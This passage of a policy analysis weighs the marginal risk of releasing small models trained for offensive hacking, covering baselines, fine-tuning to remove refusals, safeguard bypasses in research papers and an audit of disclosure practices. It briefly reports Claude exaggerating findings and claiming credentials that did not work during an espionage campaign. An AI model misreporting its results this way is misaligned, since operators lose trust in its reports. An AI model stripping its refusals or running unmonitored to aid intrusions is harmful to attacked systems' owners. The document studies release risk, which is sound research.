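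Claude often exaggerated its findings during the campaign and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled staff already, so the campaign shows that AI can replace labour, but not that it can make a novice dangerous.

Anthropic's later work bears more on novices. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group received the maximum risk score. It used 30 catalogued attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number, but it differed from them in how it chained the techniques together. Across all the accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the risk score (r = 0.28). But Anthropic devised the score,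 which measures how concerning an account's activity looks, not how many computers its owner broke into.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting a wider range of users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It considers AI's effect across a whole attack a more pronounced risk than AI-written exploits.

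These reports may not be representative, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and chose the September cases because they were notable. According to TechTarget, Verizon's researchers, working with Anthropic, found that fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This fits the idea that attackers use AI to do familiar things faster, but attackers without AI also rely mostly on familiar techniques, so the figure can't show that AI increased the harm. Kutscher, looking back on Mandiant's investigations, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

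The evidence is strong enough to conclude that attackers gain something from better use of known techniques. It is much weaker on the size of that gain, and weaker still for small models. The espionage group used a large hosted model whose maker could detect the group and ban its accounts. An attacker who runs a small model on their own machine avoids that supervision, but nobody has shown a small model running a campaign of this kind.

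### Privilege escalation only helps someone who is already inside

For a model like the Vienna one, the first factor in the product is smaller than the number of badly configured machines, because it includes only those that an intruder has already logged in to.

This also limits how much attackers benefit. Suppose intruders already gain full control of half the machines they enter. Even a perfect escalation agent could then at most double the number of machines they control, and it would not directly help them enter more. A new exploit that works over the internet is not limited in this way, because it can let intruders into machines that nobody could enter before.

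But footholds are not scarce for all attackers. Kutscher describes criminal groups that gain access and pass it to other groups, which deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An earlier compromise was the entry route in 30% of ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024. Attackers who receive access this way already have the foothold that the Vienna model does not provide.

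Attackers also exploit misconfigurations after they break in. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups exploited badly configured certificate templates in Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages accounts across a company, to create administrator accounts. Attackers value privilege escalation enough to use zero-days for it. Charrier and colleagues list it as the second most common purpose of the zero-days they tracked, after running code on a remote machine. But an attacker who uses a zero-day this way has probably found no textbook mistake to use instead.

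So far, though, few attackers seem to ask AI for help with privilege escalation. It made up 2.4% of the malicious actions that Guru and colleagues recorded, and attackers used Claude far more to write and disguise malware. They may not need help once they are inside a system, or the available models may not have been reliable or willing enough. If reliability was the obstacle, a trained local model would remove it, and the low figure would be a poor predictor of future demand.

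### Why coordinated disclosure does not fit a gain in skill

Normann and colleagues describe disclosure to vendors as "not applicable" to their work, which is correct as a matter of procedure. Coordinated disclosure, the usual delay before publishing a new flaw, is useful because one company can fix the flaw for all its customers while few people can exploit it.

The weaknesses that a more skilful agent exploits are spread over many thousands of separately managed computers, so no single company can correct them all. The computers' owners have had the relevant advice for years. If the researchers delayed publication by 90 days, nobody would use the time to prepare a fix unless the researchers organised that work themselves. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* lists the dates by which US federal civilian agencies must deal with each flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities,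 but the catalogue has no entry or deadline for an improvement in an agent's skill.

Work can therefore be dangerous even when the disclosure procedure is "not applicable" to it. Researchers have a procedure to follow when they find a minor flaw in an obscure program, but none when they make thousands of known flaws easier to exploit.

Happe and Cito propose extending disclosure to model providers. Nine of the 54 papers in their audit got around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider, although three teams contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. Reporting a bypass makes sense for a hosted model, because the provider can tighten its filters for every user, but it does little for a small open-weight model that people already run on their own machines.

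Advice to defenders is probably the closest thing to a patch. Happe and Cito found such advice in 17 of the 54 papers. Thirteen offered only general hardening measures, and four had advice specific to AI attackers, such as traps that waste a language model's time. General advice is useful because the attacks are well known and the standard countermeasures work against them. But every administrator has to act on it separately, and judging by Verizon's patching figures, that may be slow.

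Once a new flaw is disclosed, owners must race to install the patch before attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's publication and its widespread exploitation is shrinking. If agents shorten it further, making them more skilled will also make new flaws more dangerous, including those that researchers disclose with every precaution.

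## How much does a recipe add to what anyone can already get?

A better agent leads to more break-ins only if attackers don't already have one about as good. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on which baseline the assessor compares it with.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. The assessor names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, works out how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to that harm, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and writes down the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against this procedure and found six of them incomplete.

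They also worked through a security example, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had had free tools for this for years, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open one. That judgment was reasonable in February 2024, but it doesn't apply to a 2026 recipe for privilege escalation, which is a different task. The researchers also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

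The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was less definite. *Public Safety*, part of its 2024 report on open-weight models, concludes that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. NTIA noted that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and that hackers might not bother to update methods that already worked.

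NTIA wrote in its report that further training might help attackers, especially those who operate regularly enough to have "rich training data and experimentation environments". That requirement was a real restriction in 2024. The remark matters more now because a team that publishes a set of traces and an environment generator supplies both the data and the environment, which removes much of the restriction.

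Kapoor and colleagues warn that their procedure cannot by itself determine whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits or account for what the public loses if a developer withholds a model.

### One model and four baselines

The Vienna results show how much the choice of baseline matters. All the models in this table were tested on the Vienna benchmark with its 20-round limit. The cost per success includes failed attempts.

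| Model | Success rate | Cost per success | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna model, 4 billion parameters | 93.3% | $0.0021 | Anyone with a consumer graphics card |
| Qwen3 4B, the same model before training | 40.8% | $0.0041 | Anyone with a consumer graphics card |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $0.012 | Anyone with a high-end consumer card |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 | Anyone with a server that can hold 160 GB of weights, or an account with a hosting company |
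| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 | Account holders, whom a provider can monitor and ban |

Normann and colleagues emphasise that Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 83 times as much per success as the Vienna model. But a thousand successes would cost only about $176 with Claude and $2 with the Vienna model, and the $174 difference would deter few criminals who want to take over a thousand machines. The more important difference is that Anthropic can see what its customers do and close their accounts.

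The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is itself an open-weight model, so anyone can already download it. It succeeded slightly more often than the Vienna project's student at about 2.2 times the cost, which is still under half a cent. The student's weights take up 8 GB and fit on the 32 GB consumer card used in the experiments, while the teacher's take up 160 GB. The recipe therefore adds the ability to run the agent offline on one such card, where no provider can monitor it.

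That ability is worth more to someone who downloads the finished weights than to someone who repeats the training. The reinforcement learning stage used four data-centre processors, which together have enough memory to run the teacher, so anyone who can rent them could skip the training and use the teacher, which is the better model. Training costs $121, which a user recovers after about 700 successes if the alternative is Claude, but only after about 47,000 if the alternative is the teacher.

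Even offline use on one card was not entirely new. Gemma 4 31B fits on the same card and succeeded in 80.8% of attempts without any special training. It also did well with minimal instructions, scoring between 77.1% and 82.5% in Normann and colleagues' test of different prompts. Compared with Gemma, the Vienna weights are 12.5 percentage points more reliable, have a cost 5.5 times lower, and can run on a smaller card. Gemma is probably the fairest baseline because the hardware and the lack of supervision are the same, and the improvement over it looks modest.

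The gain over the untrained Qwen3 4B is 52.5 points. This figure measures the effect of the training, so it is the right one for judging the recipe as research, but not for judging what attackers gained.

The 20-round limit also makes the trained model look better by comparison. DeepSeek V3.2, an older and larger model, succeeded in only 52.5% of attempts within 20 rounds but in 92.5% within 60, so a patient intruder could get much the same reliability from it. Speed may still matter on a monitored server, and the Vienna model has an advantage there even over Claude, succeeding in 78.3% of attempts within five rounds compared with Claude's 66.7%. The local cost estimates are based on a card that handles many requests at once, so someone attacking one machine at a time would pay more per success.

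### What a little effort gets from an existing model

Attackers can improve a model without a published recipe, so the baseline should include easy improvements of this kind. For example, one component that Probst and colleagues added to their agent program makes the model analyse each result before choosing the next command. In tests with hints, this component alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to 50% on the Vienna benchmark.

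How much of this belongs in the baseline depends on the hints. Probst and colleagues argue that the hints resemble what an attacker would learn from ordinary scanning tools or from earlier stages of an intrusion. This is partly convincing, but each hint pointed towards the right part of the system, whereas a scan tends to return a long list of possibilities, most of them useless. With all the components in place, the realistic figure for the two small models is somewhere between the 17% they managed without hints and the 67% with them.

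The experiment also gives an idea of what training adds. Without hints, none of the models searched for passwords in files, not even GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model. The trained Vienna model solves those machines every time without being told where to look. But its base model is newer and better than the ones Probst and colleagues used, so training doesn't account for all of the difference.

A second study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of data-centre processor time, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. It tested an agent built on an open coding model with 32 billion parameters on 36 capture-the-flag puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% in a single attempt. The best use of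 the budget raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

Wei and colleagues tried five ways to spend the money, from repeating the attempt to training the model on 33 of its own successful traces. Letting the model revise its instructions after each failure worked best, but this only helps when an attacker can start over, as with a copied file. A live server may lock the account after a few failures, and they assess such targets separately, counting only one attempt. The headline gain comes from the easier case, where the attacker can start over, and part of it comes from having more tries.

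Wei and colleagues conclude that a risk assessment should include the modifications an attacker could make cheaply. If $36 makes existing models noticeably better, a new release adds less than it appears to, but the same $36 might also improve the new release. A fair estimate of marginal risk would compare existing models with the new release after similar effort on each, but few assessors have the budget to do that.

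### Worst-case tests before release

OpenAI went further before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, because they expected outsiders to try the same thing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

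They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability. They then tried to maximise its skill in biology and cyber security. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with access to a terminal and the web, except for sites with solutions. They held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also tested the model on five *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a sequence of steps.

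The training achieved very little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models. On the cyber ranges, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. Several other methods each gained at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be feasible against a private copy of some software but would be conspicuous on a live system.

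These results, along with a broader assessment of threats and safeguards, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company did not release the retrained weights and described the training only in outline.

The security test had a questionable baseline, however. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but in security they compared it only with o3. OpenAI can monitor o3's users and cut them off, so a somewhat weaker model that anyone can download could still add risk. The comparison was mainly useful for judging gpt-oss in absolute terms, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below the "High" level in its risk framework and a weaker model would presumably fall below that level too.

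OpenAI's expensive training barely moved the scores, while the Vienna team more than doubled its model's success rate for $121. The two projects started with very different models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its remaining failures to general problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon. The Vienna model was small and had more room to improve, and its test was narrow, mostly covering kinds of weakness it had practised. A worst-case test across a broad subject can therefore miss a large gain on one narrow task. A developer of general-purpose models could pass such a test honestly and still release a model that someone else trains to excel at one such task.

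In 2026, Thinking Machines made marginal risk the explicit criterion for its Inkling models, examining whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already in circulation. The company ran its own evaluations and gave early access to four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tested the model on cyber security and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company also tested versions it had retrained to comply with harmful requests. In all three sets of tests, it found nothing substantially beyond what existing open models could do.

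Thinking Machines calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use. That question is useful because ease of use is most of what a small specialised model offers. But Thinking Machines only describes fine-tuning to remove refusals, which is the first half of what OpenAI did, and not training the models to become better attackers. Its post also gives conclusions without scores.

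For a security recipe, the part of the method worth keeping is the attempt to find out what a well-funded outsider could do with the files. Normann and colleagues report how their finished model performs, not what such an outsider could make of it. Even if we knew what an outsider could do with the weights, we would still need to assess the generator and training code.

### How far open models trail closed ones

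Any comparison with existing models soon goes out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how quickly by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The high end comes from cyber ranges, where it matched a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it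 has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a range cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Later tests suggest that the delay has stayed about the same while the abilities have grown. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Claude Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,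 from the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index and finds a slightly longer delay.

Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a route into that network. If the delay between closed and open models holds, people will be able to download comparable models during 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

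Most of the leading open models are far too large for a home computer, so small models trail by a further, unmeasured distance. A post-training recipe shortens that distance, so another way to think about marginal risk is how much sooner a release puts an ability on ordinary hardware. Small general models improve even without security recipes. In Normann and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024, succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, while Qwen3 4B, from 2025, succeeded in 40.8% before any security training. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that part of the Vienna model's lead is temporary, although attackers could still use the model before others catch up.

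### When every release raises the baseline

When each developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, small increases in risk can add up without anyone assessing the total, because each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI recognised that this applied to their own method, and they say developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

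Open-weight models improved quickly in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, got to step 11 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 averaged step 17 and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It judged Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps. By November, five months after GLM-5.2's release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was downloadable and was matching Claude Mythos 5 on better-protected networks. An assessor who compared each model only with the one before it would have missed most of this change.

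A group's own releases can raise the baseline for its later ones. The Vienna team's November model scored slightly below its March model, so it probably added almost nothing to the group's earlier work. That is a fair argument for the November release, but it depends on the group having already released models by July, and it could not have justified those earlier releases.

Some argue that refusing to publish would change little because somebody else will publish something similar. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies this argument to the dispute over restricting Anthropic's most capable cyber models. Uren thinks the Five Eyes security agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe that anyone can limit such abilities to benign users. Thinking Machines similarly observes that defenders already face open models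 at or above Inkling's level.

The argument that someone else will soon release the same thing is strong for large general models, since several companies are competing to release them and one company holding back delays the rest very little. It is weaker for a specialised recipe. Fewer groups build environment generators for privilege escalation, and those that do may keep them private, so one team's decision to publish could make the recipe available months or more earlier. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they help cause the releases they consider inevitable.

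Another reply is that defences improve too. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their procedure, and Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to publish today may become safe later, as organisations patch their systems and learn to catch attacks. A rising baseline would then do no harm as long as defenders kept pace. The evidence so far is discouraging. The median time to patch grew in Verizon's latest figures, and administrators have known for decades how to fix the mistakes that the Vienna model exploits.

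Comparing releases one at a time hides how much they add in total. The most direct way to reveal the total is to keep the reference point fixed. A developer can compare each release with what was available on a set date, or set an absolute level that no release may exceed, as OpenAI's framework does with its "High" category. Fixed levels suit general models better than recipes, though. OpenAI's levels concern severe harm, and a model that only escalates privileges is unlikely to reach one by itself, even if a criminal can download other small models for the other steps in an intrusion.

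## What do other developers publish, and what do they hold back?

The Vienna team published its weights along with its traces, generators and code, so anyone can run its agent or train a new one. Most other groups that train models for attack tasks publish only some of these. Few developers give a reason for leaving something out, so it is often hard to tell whether they did so out of caution.

### Two recipes from Amazon

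The best-documented comparisons are *Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo*, two 2025 projects from Amazon's AWS AI Labs. The same five people wrote both papers, led by Terry Yue Zhuo of Monash University, who was an intern at Amazon. In each project, they trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to solve capture-the-flag puzzles. Only the 8-billion-parameter model is under the 10-billion limit for a small model.

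Both projects started from public material. For *Cyber-Zero*, the team collected 6,188 write-ups in which contest players explain how they solved a puzzle. Language models turned these into simulated attempts, and the team trained on 9,464 of them. For *CTF-Dojo*, the team's software instead converted 658 puzzles from a teaching archive at Arizona State University into working practice machines in isolated containers. Teacher models solved 274 of the puzzles, which yielded 486 training traces, with at most two per puzzle.

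The researchers tested both sets of models on the same 323 puzzles, which range from high-school to professional level.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | After *Cyber-Zero* | After *CTF-Dojo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The headline gains, 11.4 and 9.9 percentage points, are those of the largest model. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved, but not enough to make it a formidable attacker. *Cyber-Zero* training helped it solve 32 more puzzles, 21 of them in the high-school set. At professional level it went from two puzzles out of 40 to four. Contest puzzles also differ from the computers that intruders attack. Many are cryptography exercises, for example, which have little to do with taking over a badly configured server.

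*CTF-Dojo* needed little data, which is the more important result for a release decision. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on its 486 traces produced most of the gain that *Cyber-Zero* got at that size from almost twenty times as many.

### What the impact statements promise

Both papers acknowledge, in very similar statements, that attackers could use the work. *Cyber-Zero* says that training without real machines makes the work more accessible, "potentially lowering the barrier to entry for both defensive and offensive applications". *CTF-Dojo* adds that the spread of advanced security skills is "not only possible but imminent". Both conclude that open research strengthens security if it comes with "appropriate" or "thoughtful" safeguards.

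Neither statement identifies a safeguard or compares ways of releasing the work, although the researchers had just explained why it might help attackers. Readers learn that the researchers thought about misuse, but not whether this changed what they did.

Around September 2025, the front page of the *Cyber-Zero* repository listed the software that generates traces, an agent program and repaired versions of the three benchmarks, but no trained weights or finished traces. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had no model or dataset linked to *Cyber-Zero*. This suggests that the team held back the weights and traces, but developers don't always link their uploads to a paper, and the team updated the repository in February 2026, so its contents may have changed.

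The *CTF-Dojo* release looks similar. The paper promises the complete source code and data pipeline, but that promise doesn't mention weights. The project's introductory page, *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, which a GitHub user has copied, offers the environment generator, but users have to collect their own traces.

The researchers also promised an open-source licence in their paper, but the licence on the page forbids commercial use, a restriction that the usual definition of open source does not allow. The licence may stop a rival company from building a product on the code, but it won't deter criminals. The introductory pages of both projects give headline gains of 13.1 points for *Cyber-Zero* and 11.6 for *CTF-Dojo*. Both figures are higher than those in the current papers, so anyone judging the risk from those pages would slightly overestimate it.

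If the weights are unpublished, Amazon's researchers withheld the artifact that loses its value fastest and released others that stay useful longer. That would be an odd choice for a team worried mainly about misuse. Zhuo and colleagues give no explanation, but the choice would make more sense if they published what other researchers would want to build on, or if the company is reluctant to distribute weights for its own reasons.

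*CTF-Dojo* explains that its traces were produced without models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because those companies' terms restrict training other models on their output. The paper records no changes to the recipe because of dual-use concerns.

### Other ways to divide a release

Kanti Labs, a little-known group, did roughly the opposite of Amazon's researchers and published the weights of two models. Both are built on the 4-billion-parameter size of Qwen3, which the Vienna agent also uses. Kanti Labs trained them for cross-site scripting, an attack that uses a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. They are meant to work as parts of a larger agent program called Strix. Kanti Labs says it releases models so that researchers can inspect the weights, reproduce local runs and test how the models fit into other software, rather than rely on a closed demonstration.

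Those are sensible reasons for publishing weights, and a closed demonstration would be hard to check. But the same reasons would apply to almost any model, and they don't address what makes this one different, which is that somebody can download it and use it against a website straight away.

*RangeFactory* (2026) takes a more selective approach. It describes a generator of practice networks for attacks that pass through several computers. The generator produced 1,148 networks and 5,541 traces, using only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The developers separate the evaluation material from the exploit guides, working attack examples and complete traces, which they release only under "a controlled, research-only policy".

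Researchers need the practice networks to measure an agent, but they can usually do without a written solution to each one. The solutions are much more useful to someone training an agent. Restricting only the solutions makes the published scores harder to check, but it shows that a team can hold back part of a project without keeping everything secret.

*CyberFactory* (2026) trained a model called OpenAegis on several security tasks, including detecting flaws, repairing them and constructing inputs that trigger them. The developers released the training tasks so that others could reproduce the work, but they write that the model carries risks and that its users "should be verified on intended usage". *RangeFactory*, by contrast, restricts traces. Both decisions are defensible, and the choice depends on whether a team worries more about people who would run an agent or about people who would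 train one. Neither project's short statement explains how it chose.

Benchmarks raise a smaller version of the same problem. *PentestEval* (2025), a set of 12 penetration-testing scenarios, promises that its materials will be reviewed and cleaned up before publication, including exploit outputs, traces, credentials and details of particular installations, to avoid directly enabling unauthorised attacks. Although this is only a promise, it is more useful than the Vienna team's early phrase "subject to dual-use review", because an outsider can compare the list with the files that eventually appear.

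Large companies can also keep a model on their own servers. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* describes a security model with 5 billion *active* parameters, which are those used to process any one piece of text; the total can be much larger. Microsoft trained it in working security environments, much as the other groups did, but to find, rank and fix vulnerabilities. Customers use it under the preview terms of their Microsoft agreements. This lets Microsoft control who uses the model, but a company that sells access has a good reason to withhold the weights even if they aren't dangerous.

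OpenAI also divided its release, publishing the ordinary gpt-oss weights but not the versions that Wallace and colleagues had retrained for their worst-case test.

| Project | Model size | Released | Restricted or missing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | 8, 14 and 32 billion | Trace generator, agent program, repaired benchmarks | No weights or finished traces listed | Open research strengthens security; no reason given for the missing files |
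| *CTF-Dojo* | 8, 14 and 32 billion | Environment generator, data pipeline | No weights or finished traces listed | Open science; no reason given for the missing files |
| Kanti Labs | 4 billion | Weights | No restriction announced | Inspection, local reproduction and integration tests |
| *RangeFactory* | No model; an environment generator | Evaluation resources | Exploit guides, attack examples and complete traces, for research only | Keeping attack material apart from evaluation |
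| *CyberFactory* | OpenAegis, a multi-task security model | Training tasks | Developers say that users of the model should be verified | Reproducibility for the tasks; risk for the model |
| *PentestEval* | No model; a benchmark | Benchmark, after a promised clean-up | Sensitive details, to be removed in the clean-up | Avoiding direct help to unauthorised attackers |
| Microsoft | 5 billion active | Model card; access for customers | Use requires an agreement with Microsoft | Defensive product |
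| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, about 120 billion | Ordinary weights | Versions retrained for attack | Tests suggested that the ordinary weights add limited harm |

These projects follow no common practice. Some groups restrict traces and others restrict models, so a team could cite precedent for nearly any combination of restrictions. The table also mixes finished releases with promises and recommendations, such as *CyberFactory*'s call for verification.

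Restricting traces also has a limited effect because much of the raw material is already online, outside these teams' control. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a specialist model with 7 billion parameters that beat a general model ten times its size on a test of penetration-testing reasoning. It was trained on a few hundred write-ups from the practice site HackTheBox and the documentation for some security tools. The finished traces still have value, because a reasoning test is easier than a real attack. CTF-Dojo's researchers also point out that generating many long traces takes a lot of computing. Someone without the traces can often start from the same public write-ups, but has to repeat that work.

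### The prompts that Fang's group withheld

Researchers faced a simpler version of this decision before they began training small models for attack. In 2024 Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang published *LLM agents can autonomously exploit one-day vulnerabilities*. A *one-day* vulnerability has been disclosed, but many owners have not yet patched it. They built their agent around an existing language model, so the prompts they wrote for it were a large part of what they had made.

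In their audit of attack-agent papers, Happe and Cito put this paper from Fang's group in the category for researchers who, for security reasons, explicitly refused to publish their code or prompts or offered them only through gated access. They put a second 2024 paper from the group, on teams of agents and previously unknown flaws, in the same category. Fang's group also told a model provider about the dangerous abilities it had seen.

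The two steps worked well together. The provider could try to make its model refuse such tasks, and in the meantime readers of the paper did not get prompts they could paste in. Withholding the prompts was not a strong barrier, since a skilled person could write and test others. But the public lost little except the ability to replicate the work exactly, and a reader who wanted to attack a server had to do some work first.

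Withholding prompts is much less useful for trained models. The Vienna model's success rate hardly changed when the team cut its instructions to a minimum, because training had moved the skill into the weights. A team with such a model could keep every prompt secret and still release a fully capable agent. To achieve an effect similar to the one Fang's group got in 2024, it would have to withhold the weights, and probably the traces and generator too.

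Other researchers didn't adopt the practice of publishing source code while withholding prompts, even when prompts mattered more. Six of the papers in the audit print their offensive prompts in full but don't publish their source code.

### An audit of 54 attack agents

Happe and Cito studied how often researchers who build autonomous attack agents report ethical precautions. They included only papers that present an agent that carries out attacks and report tests of it. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and kept 35 of 215 results. They added 19 papers that the search had missed, most of them preprints, which they found among papers citing two early works in the field.

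The two researchers scored the 54 papers on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of research ethics published by the US Department of Homeland Security, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored every paper, two language models scored them again, and both researchers settled the disagreements.

They found that 31 of the papers (57%) recognise dual use, but only eight (15%) report a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete if it was a report to a software maker or model provider, a restriction on access, or advice to defenders specifically about AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognise dual use, 77% report none of these.

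The gap depends on how strictly one counts. If general security advice qualifies as a countermeasure, the share of papers with one rises to a third. Happe and Cito also tried the most generous reading they could think of. They assumed that every team that didn't mention its code was deliberately protecting the public, and that every team that took precautions in its laboratory understood the wider risk. Under those assumptions, 96% of papers recognise the danger and 70% do something about it. The researchers know the assumptions are much too generous, but the figures give an upper limit.

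In 91% of the papers, the researchers describe laboratory precautions against accidental damage by the agent, such as isolated machines or human approval of commands. It was therefore normal for the Vienna work to use containers and to lack an equivalent protection for people outside the laboratory.

Only four papers explicitly weigh harms against benefits and state a decision to go ahead. Only two mention that better language models will make their agent more useful to attackers, while seven others welcome the improved performance without mentioning that risk. The Vienna group was therefore unusual in 2023 when it included the state of the models in its case for release, remarking that local models were not yet good enough.

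### Why openness and concern go together

The audit's figures on publication are as follows.

| What the paper reports about its code or prompts | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code published | 21 | 39% |
| Offensive prompts printed, source code not published | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or gated for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Happe and Cito found that papers that discuss dual use are more likely to release their code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that released them, 70% discuss dual use, compared with 44% of the 27 that didn't. The papers that released them are also more likely to give defenders some advice, if general advice counts (41% against 26%).

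Researchers who address publication, whatever they decide, seem more likely to discuss dual use than those who don't bring it up. The audit's counts imply that three of the four papers with an explicit restriction discuss dual use, about the same proportion as among the papers that released something. Only nine of the 23 papers that never mention availability do. Those 23 make up most of the group that released nothing, so the group's lower overall rate doesn't show that researchers who choose to withhold are indifferent to dual use.

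The difference has ordinary explanations. A team that puts an attack agent online can expect questions about it and has reason to prepare an answer, while a team that never planned to share its code may see nothing to justify. Some of the difference may also be luck. With 27 papers on each side, a gap at least as large as the one between 70% and 44% would appear about one time in ten even if release and concern were unrelated.

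Keeping code private without explanation protects the public to some extent, because nobody can download code that stays on a university server. But outsiders have no stated decision to examine. The team might publish the code a year later, when a colleague asks for it, without having considered the risk at either point.

### How far the audit applies to training recipes

Happe and Cito scored only what researchers wrote in their papers, and they treat a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct. Some teams will have discussed the risks at length and left the discussion out of the paper for lack of space, and others may have put restrictions in a repository that the paper doesn't mention. The audit can't show how common either is, but the differences between the *CTF-Dojo* paper and its repository suggest this is worth checking.

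The auditors co-wrote five of the 54 papers they audited, including the Vienna paper, and one of the two early works from which they traced citations. This is awkward, but it can't account for the main result, because at least 53% of the other 49 papers recognise dual use and at most 16% report a concrete mitigation.

A more serious limit is that the audit covers only agents. It leaves out benchmarks and programs that only solve contest puzzles, including *PentestEval*, *Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo*. These omissions don't all skew the findings in the same direction. *PentestEval* promised to remove dangerous details before release, while *Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo*, both from Amazon, would probably have joined the majority that recognises dual use but reports no concrete mitigation.

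The scoring doesn't suit training recipes very well either. It records whether a team released its source code or prompts, but has no separate entry for weights, traces or an environment generator. A team that published only its training code would get the same score as one that published a finished attack model with everything needed to make another. This matters little for an agent built around somebody else's model, because code and prompts are most of what there is to release. But the most important decision about a recipe is which parts to release, and the scoring doesn't record that.

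## What has publishing attack tools done for attackers and for defenders?

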